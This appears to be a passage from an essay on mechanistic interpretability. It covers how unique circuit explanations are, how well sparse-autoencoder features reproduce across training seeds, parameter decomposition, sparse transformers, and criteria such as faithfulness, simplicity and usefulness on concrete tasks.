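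A better objection is that their test for circuits is weak. It asks whether a part of the network could do the job alone, which is a different question from whether the whole network does the job that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has an example small enough to check by hand. An input X is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit consisting of A alone always gives the right output, as does a circuit consisting of B alone. Changing the nodes one at a time separates them:

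| | X = 1, nothing changed | X = 1, A set to 0 | X = 1, B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes passes all three tests. Someone who preferred the smallest circuit would have rejected it after the first test and kept two wrong ones. When a network has backups, simplicity is a bad tie-breaker, and it is better to choose between the circuits by running more interventions.

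Interventions didn't produce a unique answer for XOR, though, because the 159 matches had already passed the swapping test. That test changes only the neurons that have a role in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule: an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out.

### Language models have alternatives too

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model's behaviour, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a group of neurons that an interpretability paper might report as responsible for an answer. It does this for pre-trained models from three families answering questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A confident answer may therefore have fewer rival explanations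 than the XOR counts suggest.

The same study found that the results depend on what "removing" a neuron means. One method sets the neuron to zero, and another gives it the value it had on a different input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Researchers choose between circuits using a score they usually call "faithfulness". It measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's output when the rest of the model is removed, which is a much weaker test than mechanistic faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the score can rank a worse circuit above a better one. In one pool of automatically discovered circuits, the misranking rate was 24.4 per cent when removed parts took values from other inputs and 46.2 per cent when they took their average values. In another pool, choosing by the score in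 misranked pairs lowered performance on held-out data by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published incompatible explanations of how the same model performs it, although each explanation looked valid.

### Different seeds, different features

Two training runs on the same data can learn different features, and we would not expect this if features were simply there to be found. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. They matched the features of the two runs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 42 per cent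 with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, and only 30 per cent with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

More runs didn't solve the problem, since even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of autoencoder, with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation, was more stable across runs than the type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

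A convincing label doesn't show that a feature will recur in another run. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

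Later results are more encouraging. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. They compared only decoder vectors, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary, so the average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures.

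Gerasimov and colleagues removed features of both kinds, taking four times as many unstable ones to allow for how rarely those are active. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features' labels more often described surface details, such as a string of letters inside a word.

The unstable features also weren't random. In each run they covered roughly the same region of the activation space, but divided it differently. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

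$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

Both sets of directions describe every point in the space exactly. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches between the runs. The same problem would arise with curves that autoencoders can tile in several equally good ways.

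Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the features of many runs and built a new autoencoder from the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder, so stability need not reduce accuracy much. However, the method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

Feature stability also depends on how many features are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would recur, so researchers could use them to flag doubtful features without training a second dictionary.

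Uniqueness is therefore a poor requirement for individual features. A claim about a group of features, or about the region they cover, can still hold with a new seed even when a claim about one particular feature does not.

### Dividing the weights

These doubts arise about transcoders because they replace the original layer with a new one. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the network's own weights into pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced the approach and aimed for the shortest description of the mechanisms used on each input. Five months later, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that method impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, and they proposed one that needs less computation.

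The current version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A correction term makes the pieces sum exactly to the matrix.

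Training then looks for pieces such that each input needs only a few of them. The network must give the same output when the unneeded pieces are removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method searches for the one that changes the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change. The earlier version tried random combinations, which can easily miss the worst one.

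This requirement should prevent feature splitting. If a layer multiplies a positive number by 1, a transcoder could use one feature for small numbers and another for large ones, each with a weight of 1, with only one active at a time. If the original weight is instead split into pieces, they must add up to 1, so two pieces of 1 would need a third of −1 to balance them. For a small number, the method might label only the first piece as necessary. But keeping the second piece too would double the output, so this labeling fails the requirement. A single piece with a weight of 1 meets it.

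Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the method balances sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders with standard training, with about equal interpretability and less splitting. It also works on attention, which transcoders leave out. For example, one pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

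The developers made these comparisons themselves, and a 67-million-parameter model is small next to the 14-billion-parameter model that Hanna and Ameisen studied with transcoders. The pieces also keep the network's original non-linear functions between them, so an effect along a path is no longer a product of fixed weights. Bushnaq and colleagues stay closer to the original network but give up the linear steps that made transcoders attractive. They also concede that their approach depends on the assumption that networks beyond toy models have separate "ground truth" mechanisms.

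### Going back to neurons, or changing the network

Neurons are faithful to the network's computation because they are what it computes with. They are also more readable than people thought, at least when strongly active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in the late layers of Gemma 3 models, between 58 and 83 per cent of transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron. In one layer, seven of the eight clearest features for position in a line followed the response of one neuron.

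The match also holds for addition. In transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, most features that write to the addition result correspond to the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

Neurons are less useful in early layers and at weaker activations, where each one responds to unrelated things. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also has other uses. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons respond more specifically to "red". Using only neurons avoids false steps but makes the steps more ambiguous.

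Training can narrow this gap if the transcoder's encoder starts from neuron directions instead of random ones. When the researchers tried this, 92 per cent of the features were close to a neuron after training, compared with 11 per cent from a random start, and training reached the same loss sooner. Closeness to a neuron doesn't prove that a feature is a real step in the computation, but it at least ties the feature to something in the original layer.

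In November 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed changing the network itself. They trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others, and then removed whatever a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. However, the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. This approach avoids using a substitute layer, which could be unfaithful to the original. But a circuit in such a model is direct evidence only about that model, and people mostly want to understand models already in use.

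### Faithfulness first

Olah sorts the complaints about transcoders into failures of faithfulness and failures of simplicity. A transcoder that is faithful but not simple takes more effort to understand, but what people learn from it is still true. If it is unfaithful, they may learn something false and not notice until the network is given unfamiliar inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likewise requires explanations to be faithful, but also requires them to be legible and carry over to other examples.

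The asymmetry is a good reason to check the Denmark loop before trusting the shorter graph. But if faithfulness always took priority, researchers would have to choose the full trace, which is perfectly faithful and useless to a person. Olah expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree and doesn't ask for an exact match. There is also no agreed way to measure it, and different methods of removing neurons give conflicting results. "Faithfulness first" is workable only if a researcher says for which interventions the description must be accurate and how large an error is acceptable.

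### A balance of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would first discard explanations that fail their conditions for validity, and only then weigh the virtues against each other. When accuracy and simplicity conflict, they look for explanations that no rival beats on both.

This is closer to Olah's view than it sounds, since it rules out simple but false explanations before any weighing begins. It also explains why the full trace is rejected. But both Copenhagen graphs could be among the unbeaten ones, and then the framework gives no reason to prefer either. It also treats simplicity as a sign of truth, which fails where a network has backup pathways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that such backups are common. It says that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and gives redundant pathways as one reason. In practice a circuit typically accounts for 60 to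 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so demanding a small circuit often means leaving a fifth or more unexplained.

### Prediction and control without uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues discuss dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. If an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that rival explanations exist. They cite a dispute over a method for aligning algorithms with networks. Critics showed that the method's interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations were still useful for prediction and control. According to Méloux and colleagues, the dispute disappears once people state what an explanation is for.

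They also point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms and nobody has to choose between them. But those two agree on every prediction, whereas rival circuits have agreed only on the tests researchers ran. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable choices of analysis lead to different circuits that are not functionally interchangeable, so someone who picks one at random may later get a wrong prediction.

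So we can give up uniqueness when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything we intend to do with them. When some of their predictions differ, it makes sense to test those, as with A and B in the two-node example.

### Usefulness on concrete tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further in late 2025. It moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and decided to judge its methods by measurable progress on concrete safety problems, and to start with the simplest method that might work. Earlier that year, Smith and colleagues had found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse-autoencoder features did, which helps explain the change.

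Testing on a concrete task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves. A graph that only looks insightful will do no better than a simple baseline, and if the baseline wins, nobody needs to train a transcoder for that task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow for this kind of test, since they count practical usefulness as one form of fruitfulness.

The weakness of task success as a criterion is that it doesn't show why a method worked. Removing gender-related features made the occupation classifier generalise better, but so did deleting gendered words, which requires no understanding of the network. People also hope to use interpretability for failures that haven't happened yet, for which there is no task to measure success. A linear probe that detects harmful requests today doesn't show what the model would do with a request the probe misses.

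How to handle the Copenhagen case also depends on the purpose. The short graph is probably good enough for someone who only wants to know why the model answers "Denmark". But someone who plans to suppress the Denmark features and expects the Copenhagen features to stay the same has to find out whether the loop is real.
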